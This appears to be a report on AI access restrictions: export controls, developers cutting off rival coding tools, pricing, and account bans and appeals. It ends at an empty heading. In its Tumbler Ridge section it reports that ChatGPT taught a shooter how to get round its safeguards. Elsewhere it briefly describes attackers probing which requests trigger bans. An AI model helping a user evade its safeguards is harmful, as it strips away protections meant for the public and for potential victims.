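China has begun to write its own restrictions. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and APIs. It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

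The Chinese draft is almost the reverse of the American order, which stopped foreigners from using models that stayed on American-controlled servers. Under the draft, a bank in Jakarta could keep sending prompts to a restricted model in China, but the developer would presumably need permission to install the model on the bank's own machines.

The API exemption keeps Chinese models on sale, but customers still depend on access that the developer or its government can end at any time. Stricter licensing of future open-weight models would matter more to most foreign users than the exemption does, because those models are the main alternative for anyone who fears losing access to American ones.

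### Sovereign AI

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for several kinds of independence from foreign suppliers. By the time of the Evian summit, the European Commission had announced plans for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres meant to give Europe its own computing power. It had also proposed laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. The loss of Fable and Mythos strengthened this existing policy. In November von der Leyen spoke of seven gigafactories for about €30 billion, and of at least €500 billion for the wider goal of European technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

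More European computing power would not by itself have prevented the June cut-off. The order bound Anthropic, so it would have applied even if Anthropic had run Fable in a data centre in Lyon. A European company running an open-weight model there would have been safe from the order, but would have had a weaker model for the hardest work. Only a European frontier model would provide both independence and the highest capability, and critics cited by Stargardter say Europe is years behind.

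Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observes that foreign leaders know they can't rely only on home-grown AI. A cheaper approach is to use American models for most work and keep an open-weight model ready for essential services. An interruption would still be disruptive, but it wouldn't stop a hospital from working.

The American government also loses if allies turn to other suppliers. In July 2025 President Trump created a programme to sell allies complete packages of American AI, with faster export licences and priority access to federal credit. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios that the June order showed the strategy behind that programme was "no longer relevant" to the officials making decisions. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the order was "inaugurating an era" of using American AI as a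 weapon against traditional allies.

### Safety, rivalry or leverage over allies

Rivalry between states explains the companies' rules on China better than safety does. Anthropic says it wants AI to serve American and allied interests, and its ownership rule covers every model it sells, including small ones that pose little danger. A rule meant only to prevent misuse would restrict only dangerous capabilities, and would let a Chinese-owned hospital in Germany apply for access to them like any other customer. Preventing distillation is a real safety reason to refuse some customers, but it is also the reason that most clearly serves Anthropic's business.

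The treatment of allies is harder to judge. American officials mostly seem to have wanted American organisations to get Mythos-class models first, which is national preference but not necessarily an attempt to control anyone. By October foreign security teams could apply for access, and no public account of the G7 talks describes a demand for anything in return. Renda's charge of weaponisation fits the effect of the June order better than what is known about its purpose.

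Leverage over allies would become the better explanation if officials tied access to unrelated concessions, such as weaker European rules for American technology companies or a trade deal. Another sign would be giving a model to a friendly government with poor security before a less friendly one with good security. A delay of a few weeks to repair American systems is consistent with a safety motive, but a delay that lasted until the next model came out would leave allies permanently one generation behind.

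Allies could learn more about why a government would cut off their access to a model by asking it for a guarantee. The government would agree in advance to show their security agencies the evidence of any dangerous flaw behind a cut-off, and to restore access once the developer fixes the flaw. A government concerned about such flaws can agree to this, but it would have more reason to refuse if it wanted to keep the threat of a cut-off for use in other negotiations.

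## Competitors cut off, and prices that differ by customer

Anthropic's rule on Chinese ownership reflected both security and commercial concerns. Developers have also acted against American software companies without claiming that those customers endangered the public. The two best-known cases involve coding tools, which help people write software. A coding-tool company buys answers from several developers' models and resells them to programmers, often competing with the developers' own tools.

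### Windsurf, June 2025

In early June 2025, with less than five days' notice, Anthropic cut off nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity it sold directly to Windsurf, a coding-tool company. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. But in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, van Klinken (2025) pointed out that nobody had confirmed the purchase.

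Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reports as the main reason. "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI," he said, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned limited computing power.

Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained about the short notice and feared such conduct would harm others too, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf’s access to Claude*. The company had been willing to pay for full capacity, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Cuts Windsurf’s Claude Access Following OpenAI Acquisition Reports*. Its users could still reach Claude in Windsurf by entering a key from their own Anthropic account, so Windsurf lost more than they did.

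A shortage may have forced Anthropic to turn somebody away, but it chose whom on commercial grounds. When Anthropic launched Claude 4 in May, Windsurf got no direct access, while its rivals Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have it from the first day, according to The American Bazaar (2025). Anthropic had launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February.

OpenAI never completed the purchase. In July Cognition, which makes Devin, bought Windsurf and announced that the tool had full access to the latest Claude models again. Windsurf's expected owner had changed in those six weeks, but its product was almost the same.

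### Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase on 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor. The contract between them let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the last day, the longest notice the contract allowed, and ruled out supplying new models before then. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reported that Cursor could also have chosen an earlier end date.

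OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract after Musk bought it. Musk had also testified that xAI distilled OpenAI's models to train its Grok chatbot, Benzinga reports. OpenAI added that it had a new level of accountability for how its upcoming model, Astra, is used.

Musk replied, "I couldn't care less." But Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said the company was talking to OpenAI, Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Within hours, Anthropic said it would increase the computing power behind Claude in Cursor.

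The cutoff never took effect. OpenAI extended access beyond 12 November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to Dunya News' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The venture investor Tunguz is therefore wrong that OpenAI cut Cursor off on 12 November. SpaceX renamed Cursor to Grok Build the week of the agreement, and the tool now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026). Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

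This outcome fits OpenAI's stated reason, because the new protections address the kind of misuse it feared. It also fits a negotiating tactic, since a company facing a deadline may accept terms it would otherwise refuse. But OpenAI's leverage was limited, because its models handled about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to Tunguz, and Cursor already offered Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July.

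Anthropic cut off Windsurf when a competitor was about to buy it, but gave Cursor more capacity after a competitor bought it. The research firm IDC (2026) suggests that Anthropic's access to SpaceX's computing power explains the difference. If so, Anthropic has no fixed rule against supplying a rival's coding tool, and decides partly based on what the rival can offer in return.

### Terms against building a competitor

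Long before these disputes, developers' standard terms included protections against competitors. OpenAI's 2025 terms barred customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic's commercial terms that year were broader, barring customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including by training a competing model, without Anthropic's approval. In its Cursor notice, OpenAI described xAI's terms as similar to its own.

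Such terms clearly allow a bank to use Claude to sort its email and clearly bar a start-up from training a chatbot on Claude's answers and selling it. A coding-tool company is harder to classify, because its product competes with Claude Code even if it never trains a model. Anthropic has wanted such companies as customers, so it evidently doesn't apply the broadest reading of the terms to them, but they can't easily know how long it will continue to tolerate them.

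Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's API access in August 2025 to enforce its terms. It said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. That exception matters for the concentration of power because rivals are among the few organisations with the skill to check each other's models.

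Developers also have trouble proving a breach, because a distilled model doesn't carry a label showing whose answers trained it. OpenAI had unusually good evidence against xAI because xAI's owner admitted the practice in court.

### What different customers pay

A developer can also serve every customer but charge some more than others for the same thing. Economists call this price discrimination when the cost of serving those customers doesn't explain the difference.

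Suppose a company sends Claude Fable 5.2 100 million input tokens in a month and receives 20 million output tokens. At Anthropic's list prices of $8 and $40 per million, each part costs $800, for a total of $1,600. The same work costs different amounts on other terms:

| Terms | Monthly bill | Why the cost of serving the customer might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1,600 | |
| US machines only, 10% extra | $1,760 | Anthropic can't use spare machines abroad |
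| Fast mode, double price | $3,200 | Each chip handles fewer requests at once |
| Volume contract, assuming 20% off | $1,280 | Steady demand is easier to plan for |
| Partner with free credits | $0 until the credits run out | No difference |

The 20% discount is only an illustration, because large customers negotiate their prices privately.

Outsiders find it hard to tell the two kinds of price apart because developers don't publish their costs. Fast mode is an example. Suppose the standard job costs Anthropic $800 to run. If fast mode doubles that cost, every customer pays twice what the work costs, and there is no price discrimination. If fast mode raises the cost only to $1,000, its users pay 3.2 times the cost, and Anthropic is charging them extra for being in a hurry.

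The regional surcharge depends on where the machines are, so an American and a Canadian who choose US-only processing pay the same. Some customers who choose it, such as government contractors, may be legally required to keep data in the country and would probably be willing to pay much more than the current 10%. The surcharge's small size suggests that it mostly reflects the provider's costs.

A developer that gives a partner free credits is openly charging customers different prices, because the partner's requests use as much computing power as anyone else's. It may give the credits to help defenders or to win future business. OpenAI's half-price offer to public bodies is similar.

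Subscriptions can put a competitor at a greater disadvantage. A subscriber pays a flat fee up to a usage limit, which suits people who can't predict their use. Suppose a developer sells its own coding tool for $200 a month, with a limit high enough to cover the whole job in the table. A rival that buys the same model at list price has to pay $1,600 to serve that customer. It can match the $200 fee only by losing $1,400 a month or switching to a cheaper model. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze, and it can happen even when the developer hasn't refused to sell to anyone.

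Charging customers different prices can also widen access. Training a model costs a great deal before the first sale, and a developer that charged everyone the same might set a price that students and small charities couldn't pay.

### Is the best model getting cheaper?

The OECD's 2026 study *Artificial Intelligence markets* tracks what customers pay for a given level of language model capability. Its price index fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or about 6% a month. The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 to 47 over the same period.

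The price of the most capable model has fallen less steadily. In March 2024 the job in the table would have cost $3,000 on Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model. It would have cost $1,000 on Opus 4.6 in early 2026, $2,000 on Fable 5 in June and $1,600 on Fable 5.2 in November. It would have cost $5,000 on Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could buy. Anthropic's best model on general sale was 47% cheaper in November 2026 than in March 2024, but 60% more expensive than at the start of 2026. Buyers got a much better model for the money, and one company's prices don't represent the whole market. Still, a customer who always needs the best model has gained less from falling prices than one who is content with last year's quality.

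Cheaper tokens don't guarantee cheaper work either, because AI agents use far more of them for each task. If a task takes five times as many tokens as before, an 80% fall in price leaves the bill unchanged.

A price index also can't show whether a particular customer is allowed to buy. If a developer withholds a model or cuts off a competitor, the average price of the models on sale may not change. The OECD lists selective access to the most capable models as a separate risk that could favour large companies in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance.

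### Rationing scarce computing power

A developer that runs short of chips can raise its prices, make everyone wait, limit each customer's use or turn some customers away. Priority service, in which customers pay to have their requests handled first at busy times, is a form of raising prices. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it rationed the model by putting API customers, who paid for every token, ahead of flat-fee subscribers.

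A developer short of capacity can use quotas and queues to spread the shortage over many customers, so an outsider should be more suspicious if it puts most of the shortage on a single competitor by cutting it off, especially if the competitor offered to pay. Capacity also depends partly on priorities, as Anthropic showed in August 2026 when it found more to offer Cursor within hours of a rival's announcement.

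AI developers can also lose access to the chips they depend on. Reflection, a start-up that builds open-source models, agreed to pay SpaceX's AI division $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029 for chips in one of its data centres, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That comes to $6.3 billion if the deal runs its full length. But after the first three months either side can end it with 90 days' notice, two weeks more than OpenAI gave Cursor. If SpaceX ended it, Reflection would have to find another large supply of chips, which is much harder than switching a coding tool to a different model.

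### Z.ai's licence for large hosts

Developers can set legal conditions on the use of open weights, even though they can't recall them. In August 2026 the Chinese developer Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Two days later it released the larger GLM-5.3 under a custom licence. According to Tunguz, companies that host the model for others and have more than $10 billion in revenue over any 12 months must pass a Z.ai security review before using it commercially.

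A hospital running GLM-5.3 on its own machines would not need a review, and neither would a small hosting company. The condition applies to very large companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which could otherwise sell access to the model without paying Z.ai. Meta set a similar condition in 2023, requiring companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for a licence to use Llama 2.

Security is a weak explanation for Z.ai's threshold. A large host reaches more people, so a failure there could do more damage, but revenue is a poor measure of how well a company protects its systems, and a small host with poor security is exempt. The threshold makes more sense as a way to get the richest users to negotiate.

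### Can a company refuse to supply a rival?

American law generally lets a business choose its customers. Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals, but courts seldom treat a refusal to sell as exclusion. The best-known exception is the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Aspen Skiing*. A company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains stopped offering a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell that owner lift tickets even at full retail price. The Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had given up profitable sales to hurt a competitor. In *Trinko* (2004), the Court said that *Aspen Skiing* was at or near the outer limit of liability under Section 2.

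Windsurf's complaint resembles *Aspen Skiing* in that Anthropic ended an existing arrangement with a customer willing to pay. But Anthropic had no monopoly. Windsurf responded by promoting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate, which shows that it had another supplier.

European law is somewhat stricter. Article 102 of the EU's main treaty bars a dominant company from abusing its position. Under the *Bronner* ruling of 1998, a refusal to supply is an abuse if it would probably eliminate all competition from the rival, has no objective justification and concerns something the rival can't do without. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice relaxed the last condition in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars. Google had refused to make a charging app from the energy company Enel compatible with the system. The court held that when a dominant company has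 built a platform for outsiders to use, a refusal can be an abuse even if the rival could survive without it. A developer's API is arguably such a platform. But the court accepted that a real threat to the platform's security could justify a refusal, and AI developers would surely use that defence.

The two systems also differ on margin squeezes. The EU treats them as a possible abuse by a dominant company, while the US Supreme Court rejected such claims in 2009 where the company had no duty to supply the rival.

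In either system, a rival would first have to show that the developer is dominant or a monopolist. That is difficult while eight developers each offer the best performance at some price, as the OECD found, and most lose that position within months. It would be easier if one company pulled far ahead. The rival would also have to disprove the developer's explanation, such as a chip shortage or a broken contract, and most of the evidence would be in the developer's files.

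Other European rules offer little help. Since September 2025, cloud customers in the EU have had the right to switch providers on two months' notice. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that these rules protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops serving them. It is also unclear whether the rules cover access to a model through an API.

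A rival that could win in court might still get its judgment after the model it wanted had been replaced. Enel first asked Google for access in 2018, more than six years before the Court of Justice ruled. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 twice in the five months after its launch.

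## Account bans and the user's right to reasons and appeal

OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days to prepare for losing access to OpenAI's models, but an ordinary user can lose an account overnight, along with the conversations and tools stored in it. Anthropic alone banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, far more than the number of parties named in any of the disputes over companies and countries.

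### How a ban happens

Software makes the first check for violations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file with a database of known illegal files. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, each used to detect a particular kind of violation.

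When the software flags a conversation, a trained OpenAI reviewer reads it in context and looks at the account's earlier behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer study or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Whether a person reviews every ban is less clear, because OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) says only that staff "may" review flagged content.

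Both companies also issue warnings. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so a business whose app serves 10,000 people could receive a warning because of what a few of them typed.

A banned Claude user has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. Most banned users can still export their data, though Anthropic may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI takes appeals by email or through its support service. It says it "may" tell a user the reasons for its decision and "may" reassess that decision. Neither company commits to a deadline on these pages.

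*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six let the provider suspend or terminate service for a violation, but none explained which violations led to which penalty. Anthropic's terms allowed a third penalty, degrading the service, but did not define it. All six also made users responsible for both their prompts and the model's answers.

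### What the figures show

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with the January and July 2026 editions of its later page, *System Trust and Reporting*. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout's *Public Data*, a campaign page that repeats Anthropic's numbers.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
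|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic doesn't explain why on its page. The company may have had more users or better detection, or a few operators may have opened huge numbers of fake accounts. Appeals succeeded three times as often, which could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it reviewed appeals more carefully.

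Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, equal to 0.37% of the 11.4 million it issued. This figure excludes any wrongful bans that users didn't appeal or that Anthropic upheld. There was about one appeal for every 29 bans.

Suppose a share *w* of bans are wrongful, a wrongly banned user appeals with probability *a*, and the reviewer recognises the mistake with probability *d*. If Anthropic never reverses a correct ban, the number of reversals is 11.4 million × *w* × *a* × *d*, so *w* is 0.37% divided by *a* × *d*. Anthropic publishes neither *a* nor *d*, and the values below are only illustrations:

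| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Mistakes the reviewer catches | Wrongful bans | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 90% | 93,000 | 0.8% |
| 20% | 70% | 300,000 | 2.6% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.7 million | 14.7% |

Every row fits the published figures equally well. Many banned users surely choose not to appeal because they know they broke the rules. Others may not know what to argue against, or may find it quicker to switch to a rival. The second column is uncertain because Anthropic reviews its own decisions, and a reviewer who trusts the classifier will tend to repeat its mistakes.

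Fake accounts also make mistaken bans of real people look rarer, because a fraud ring with 10,000 accounts adds 10,000 correct bans to the total. If 10 million of the banned accounts belonged to fraud rings, the 42,000 reversals would be 3% of the remaining 1.4 million.

An outside auditor could settle most of this cheaply by drawing 2,000 bans at random, including ones nobody appealed, and reviewing each with full access to the evidence. If 40 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

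Anthropic doesn't break down its totals by reason or country, or separate individuals from organisations. It counts people who signed up from an unsupported region together with people who misused the model, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 11.4 million did anything dangerous.

OpenAI's global figures on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government data requests and child safety, but not bans or appeals. It publishes European moderation data separately. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that these data count warnings as suspensions and that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. This would make them hard to compare with Anthropic's totals. OpenAI's threat reports count disrupted networks, each of which can contain any number of accounts. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts the total at more than 40 between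 February 2024 and October 2025.

### Bans on spies and fraudsters

The threat reports show why a company needs the power to ban people quickly. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI describes a cluster of accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing, or tricking people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. The activity fitted the needs of Chinese intelligence and overlapped with hacking groups that outside security firms already tracked. The email address used to register at least one of the accounts had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

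In February 2026 OpenAI reported banning accounts linked to Rybar, a network of Russian origin. According to *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the users wrote and translated posts for Rybar's own channels and wrote batches of comments for X and Telegram accounts with no open connection to it. That summer, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a fraud business in Cambodia that had used ChatGPT to run fake investment and romance schemes and to impersonate the police. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp.

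OpenAI selected and reported these cases itself, though the security firms' research and the WhatsApp tip give two of them some outside support. The bans probably slowed these groups more than they stopped them. In 2025, OpenAI assessed that such groups used AI to do familiar things faster and did not gain new offensive abilities. A banned group can also switch to an open-weight model, which requires no account.

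### People and firms that lost work

The clearest documented mistake involves Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Anthropic shut down more than 60 of Belo's Claude accounts at once and cited a breach of the usage policy in an email, without saying which rule had been broken or what anyone had done. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Belo could respond only through a Google form. Anthropic later restored access, and the suspension turned out to be a false positive, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation*.

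Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, had complained publicly on X, and the international press picked up the story. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the publicity sped up the review, but a company without an audience would have had only the appeal form.

Other reports are harder to check. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an anonymous poster describes an April 2026 ban that covered a whole organisation, including administrators who had received no warning. The firm was still waiting for an answer a day and a half after it appealed. The poster believed that one person's behaviour had triggered the ban, and pointed out that a disgruntled employee could deliberately get their employer banned this way.

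In *Account Deactivated*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a subscriber of three years reports losing an account on 9 July 2026 without a clear explanation. The subscriber had built more than 30 custom versions of ChatGPT and 15 agents for work. People banned for good reason also say they did nothing wrong, so the post is weak evidence by itself. But OpenAI's support staff acknowledged on the same forum that a known fault had wrongly deactivated some accounts. Users there complained that the company rejected their appeals without explanation after the fault.

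A mistaken ban does the most damage to people who have built something on their account. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes can switch to another chatbot the same evening, but a small business that runs its orders through 15 agents may need weeks to rebuild them, because an exported chat history won't restore them.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school before taking her own life. DW reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

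In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025 and human reviewers had examined it. They found a violation of the usage policy but no "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for contacting the police. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed the user's second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

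OpenAI had started revising its threshold some months before the letter. The official test is still an "imminent and credible" risk, but a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time for OpenAI to treat a threat as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account if it were discovered under the new rules. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for not alerting the police.

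British Columbia sued OpenAI in September, alleging that the company's own reviewers recommended telling the police and that management refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested the claim. OpenAI declined to give the province the chat records and has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that Canadian courts should hear them. Days later, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that an American journalist had revealed some of the conversations, which showed ChatGPT teaching the shooter how to get round its safeguards.

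The province says one telephone call could have prevented the killings. That is possible, but CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* notes that the police already knew her well. They had gone to the home on several mental-health calls, and had once seized guns from the household and then returned them to their lawful owner.

OpenAI judged this case privately, and the public learned of the decision only because people died. Outside review could help catch cases where a ban is not enough, as well as cases where it goes too far. But looser criteria for calling the police will also bring more false alarms. A mistaken report may send armed officers to a novelist's home, which is more serious than wrongly losing an account.

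Canada has proposed taking part of this judgement away from companies. Under Bill C-34, chatbot services would have to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to hurt someone and direct the user to human help. A new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when to notify the police, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

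### Standards for a fair decision

Campaigners and scholars published the Santa Clara Principles in 2018, and revised them in 2021, to address a similar problem, the removal of posts and accounts by social media companies. The voluntary principles ask a company to publish figures on what it removes, tell affected users which rule they broke and how it detected the breach, and offer an appeal. Someone not involved in the first decision should hear the appeal, and the user should be able to add information and get a reasoned answer.

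The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) turned much of this into law. Together, the two texts give five tests for an account ban:

- Notice: does the user learn of the ban, and how long it lasts, when it takes effect?
- Reasons: does the user learn the rule and the conduct that broke it?
- Proportionality: would a warning, or a block on one feature or one employee, have been enough?
- Appeal: can the user answer the charge before a person who didn't make the decision?
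- Independent review: can the user then go to somebody the company doesn't control?

The statement of reasons is the most detailed of the DSA's requirements. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), it must give the restriction and its duration, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, and the ways to challenge it. The email that Belo described would not meet this requirement because it does not adequately state the facts behind the restriction.

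These duties depend on what kind of service a company provides:

| DSA article | What it requires | Services it covers | Does it reach an AI assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Clear terms, enforced objectively and proportionately | All intermediary services, including search engines | Yes for web search, and arguably for the rest |
| 17 | A statement of reasons for a ban or removal | Hosting services, which store what users provide | Disputed for private chats |
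| 20 | A free internal complaint system, with decisions not left wholly to machines | Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public | Public features, such as a catalogue of custom chatbots |
| 21 | A certified outside body to settle disputes, without binding force | Online platforms | Public features only |

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts and custom chatbots at users' request. If they are right, Article 17 covers a ban imposed for what a user typed. But lawmakers had stored posts and files in mind, and scholars still disagree about how to classify even ordinary search engines. Users also go to a chatbot mainly for answers, and the storage is incidental.

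On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which will require risk assessments and independent audits from January 2027. The status of its chat function remains open, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). The designation does not by itself give a banned user a complaint procedure, because DSA Articles 20 and 21 apply to platforms, not search engines.

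OpenAI and Anthropic read the DSA differently. OpenAI's DSA report covers ChatGPT itself, its search function and its catalogue of custom chatbots, and OpenAI says users can challenge "certain" decisions under Article 20. Anthropic accepts that "some aspects" of Claude.ai fall under the act. API customers have the weakest claim to reasons and appeal, because a service that only processes text and returns an answer looks least like a host.

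Even if a chatbot counted as a host, Article 17 would cover only bans that a company imposes because of content the user provided. It probably wouldn't cover a ban for signing up from the wrong country. Europeans have two other protections. Data protection law lets people demand human intervention in some purely automated decisions that seriously affect them. Consumer law can strike out unfair terms, and Pandit and colleagues argue that the terms of AI services may well be unfair.

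### What American law leaves to the provider

In the United States, a banned user's rights come mostly from the contract. Constitutional due process binds governments, not private companies, and no general federal law requires an AI company to explain a ban. Courts in states such as California read a duty of good faith into every contract, but they seldom let it override a provider's express right to end the service. Terms also commonly cap damages near the amount the customer has paid, so a designer who pays $20 a month and loses a $20,000 job because of a ban might recover a few hundred dollars at best.

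Some limits remain. A provider has to keep its specific promises, such as a refund or a notice period, and large customers can negotiate these, as Cursor evidently did. Laws against discrimination restrict refusals based on race or religion. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech that the officials dislike. The user would still have to find out about such coercion, which is difficult when the provider gives no reasons for the ban.

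### Would reasons help attackers?

A company can object that explaining a ban helps criminals avoid the next one. This concern is serious when one attacker controls hundreds of accounts. The attacker can send a slightly different request from each account, see which accounts get banned, and work out which requests trigger a ban. A precise explanation would save much of that effort.

An attacker with several accounts can already learn a good deal by seeing which ones are banned. An honest user with one account can't make that comparison, so withholding reasons deprives the innocent user of more information than the attacker. A provider can also give a useful reason without revealing how its detection works. A user who reads "You asked for help writing ransomware on 3 May" knows what to contest, and the provider hasn't disclosed the classifier, its threshold or the other signals it used. The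 DSA requires about this much detail. It also exempts deceptive bulk commercial content from the duty to give reasons, which removes many of the worst cases.

Banks have faced this problem for decades. US law forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has reported the customer's transactions as suspicious, because a launderer could then move the money. As a result, banks often close accounts without explanation, and an innocent customer may never learn why. Many banned AI users describe a similar experience.

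Britain has tried to limit the secrecy to cases that need it. Banks must generally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation before closing an account opened since 28 April 2026, with exceptions for suspected crime. A customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent and free. The ombudsman can examine evidence that the bank may not show the customer.

AI companies could copy that last arrangement without helping attackers. They would give the user a short reason and let an outside reviewer see the full file. For suspected espionage, they could delay even the short reason. But banks often stay silent because the law requires it, while AI companies usually choose to. If they choose silence for every ban, a small business gets no more explanation than a spy does.

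### When a ban is a sign of control

The Belo case looks like a careless mistake, and the bans on phishing and fraud look like ordinary safety work. Neither suggests that a company is using bans to hold on to power. There would be more reason to suspect this if people lost their accounts for criticising the company, supporting a particular political party or working for a competitor, while others who used the model in the same way kept theirs.

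Influence operations are the hardest cases because the content is political. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage criticism of the United States. One account on X, probably also fake, posted an AI-edited picture of a data centre. Deceiving people about who is speaking is a fair reason for a ban, whatever the message. But OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in the subject, and readers have to trust it to tell fake critics from real ones. A company that applied the rule evenly would also ban fake accounts that praised data centres.

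A provider can also use its rules as a pretext for banning a competitor. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access in 2025 for breaching its terms, it said publicly what the breach was, so OpenAI could respond. A start-up told only that it had committed a "usage policy violation" could not tell whether the provider had banned it by mistake or to slow it down.

A ban also gives a company less power when users can turn to other providers. A person banned from Claude can still buy ChatGPT, as long as the companies decide separately. OpenAI says it shares information about threats with industry partners, which makes sense for a fraud ring that moves from one service to the next. If companies began sharing lists of banned people and tied them to government IDs, one company's mistake or grudge could shut somebody out of every leading model.

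## GPS, encryption and satellite imagery: earlier technologies with restricted access

The restrictions on AI models are too new for anyone to know their long-term effects. But the US government restricted several earlier technologies for years, and we now know how most of those cases turned out. Soldiers and civilians both used GPS, encryption software and satellite images, and in each case some users could get a better version than others.

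### A deliberately worse GPS signal

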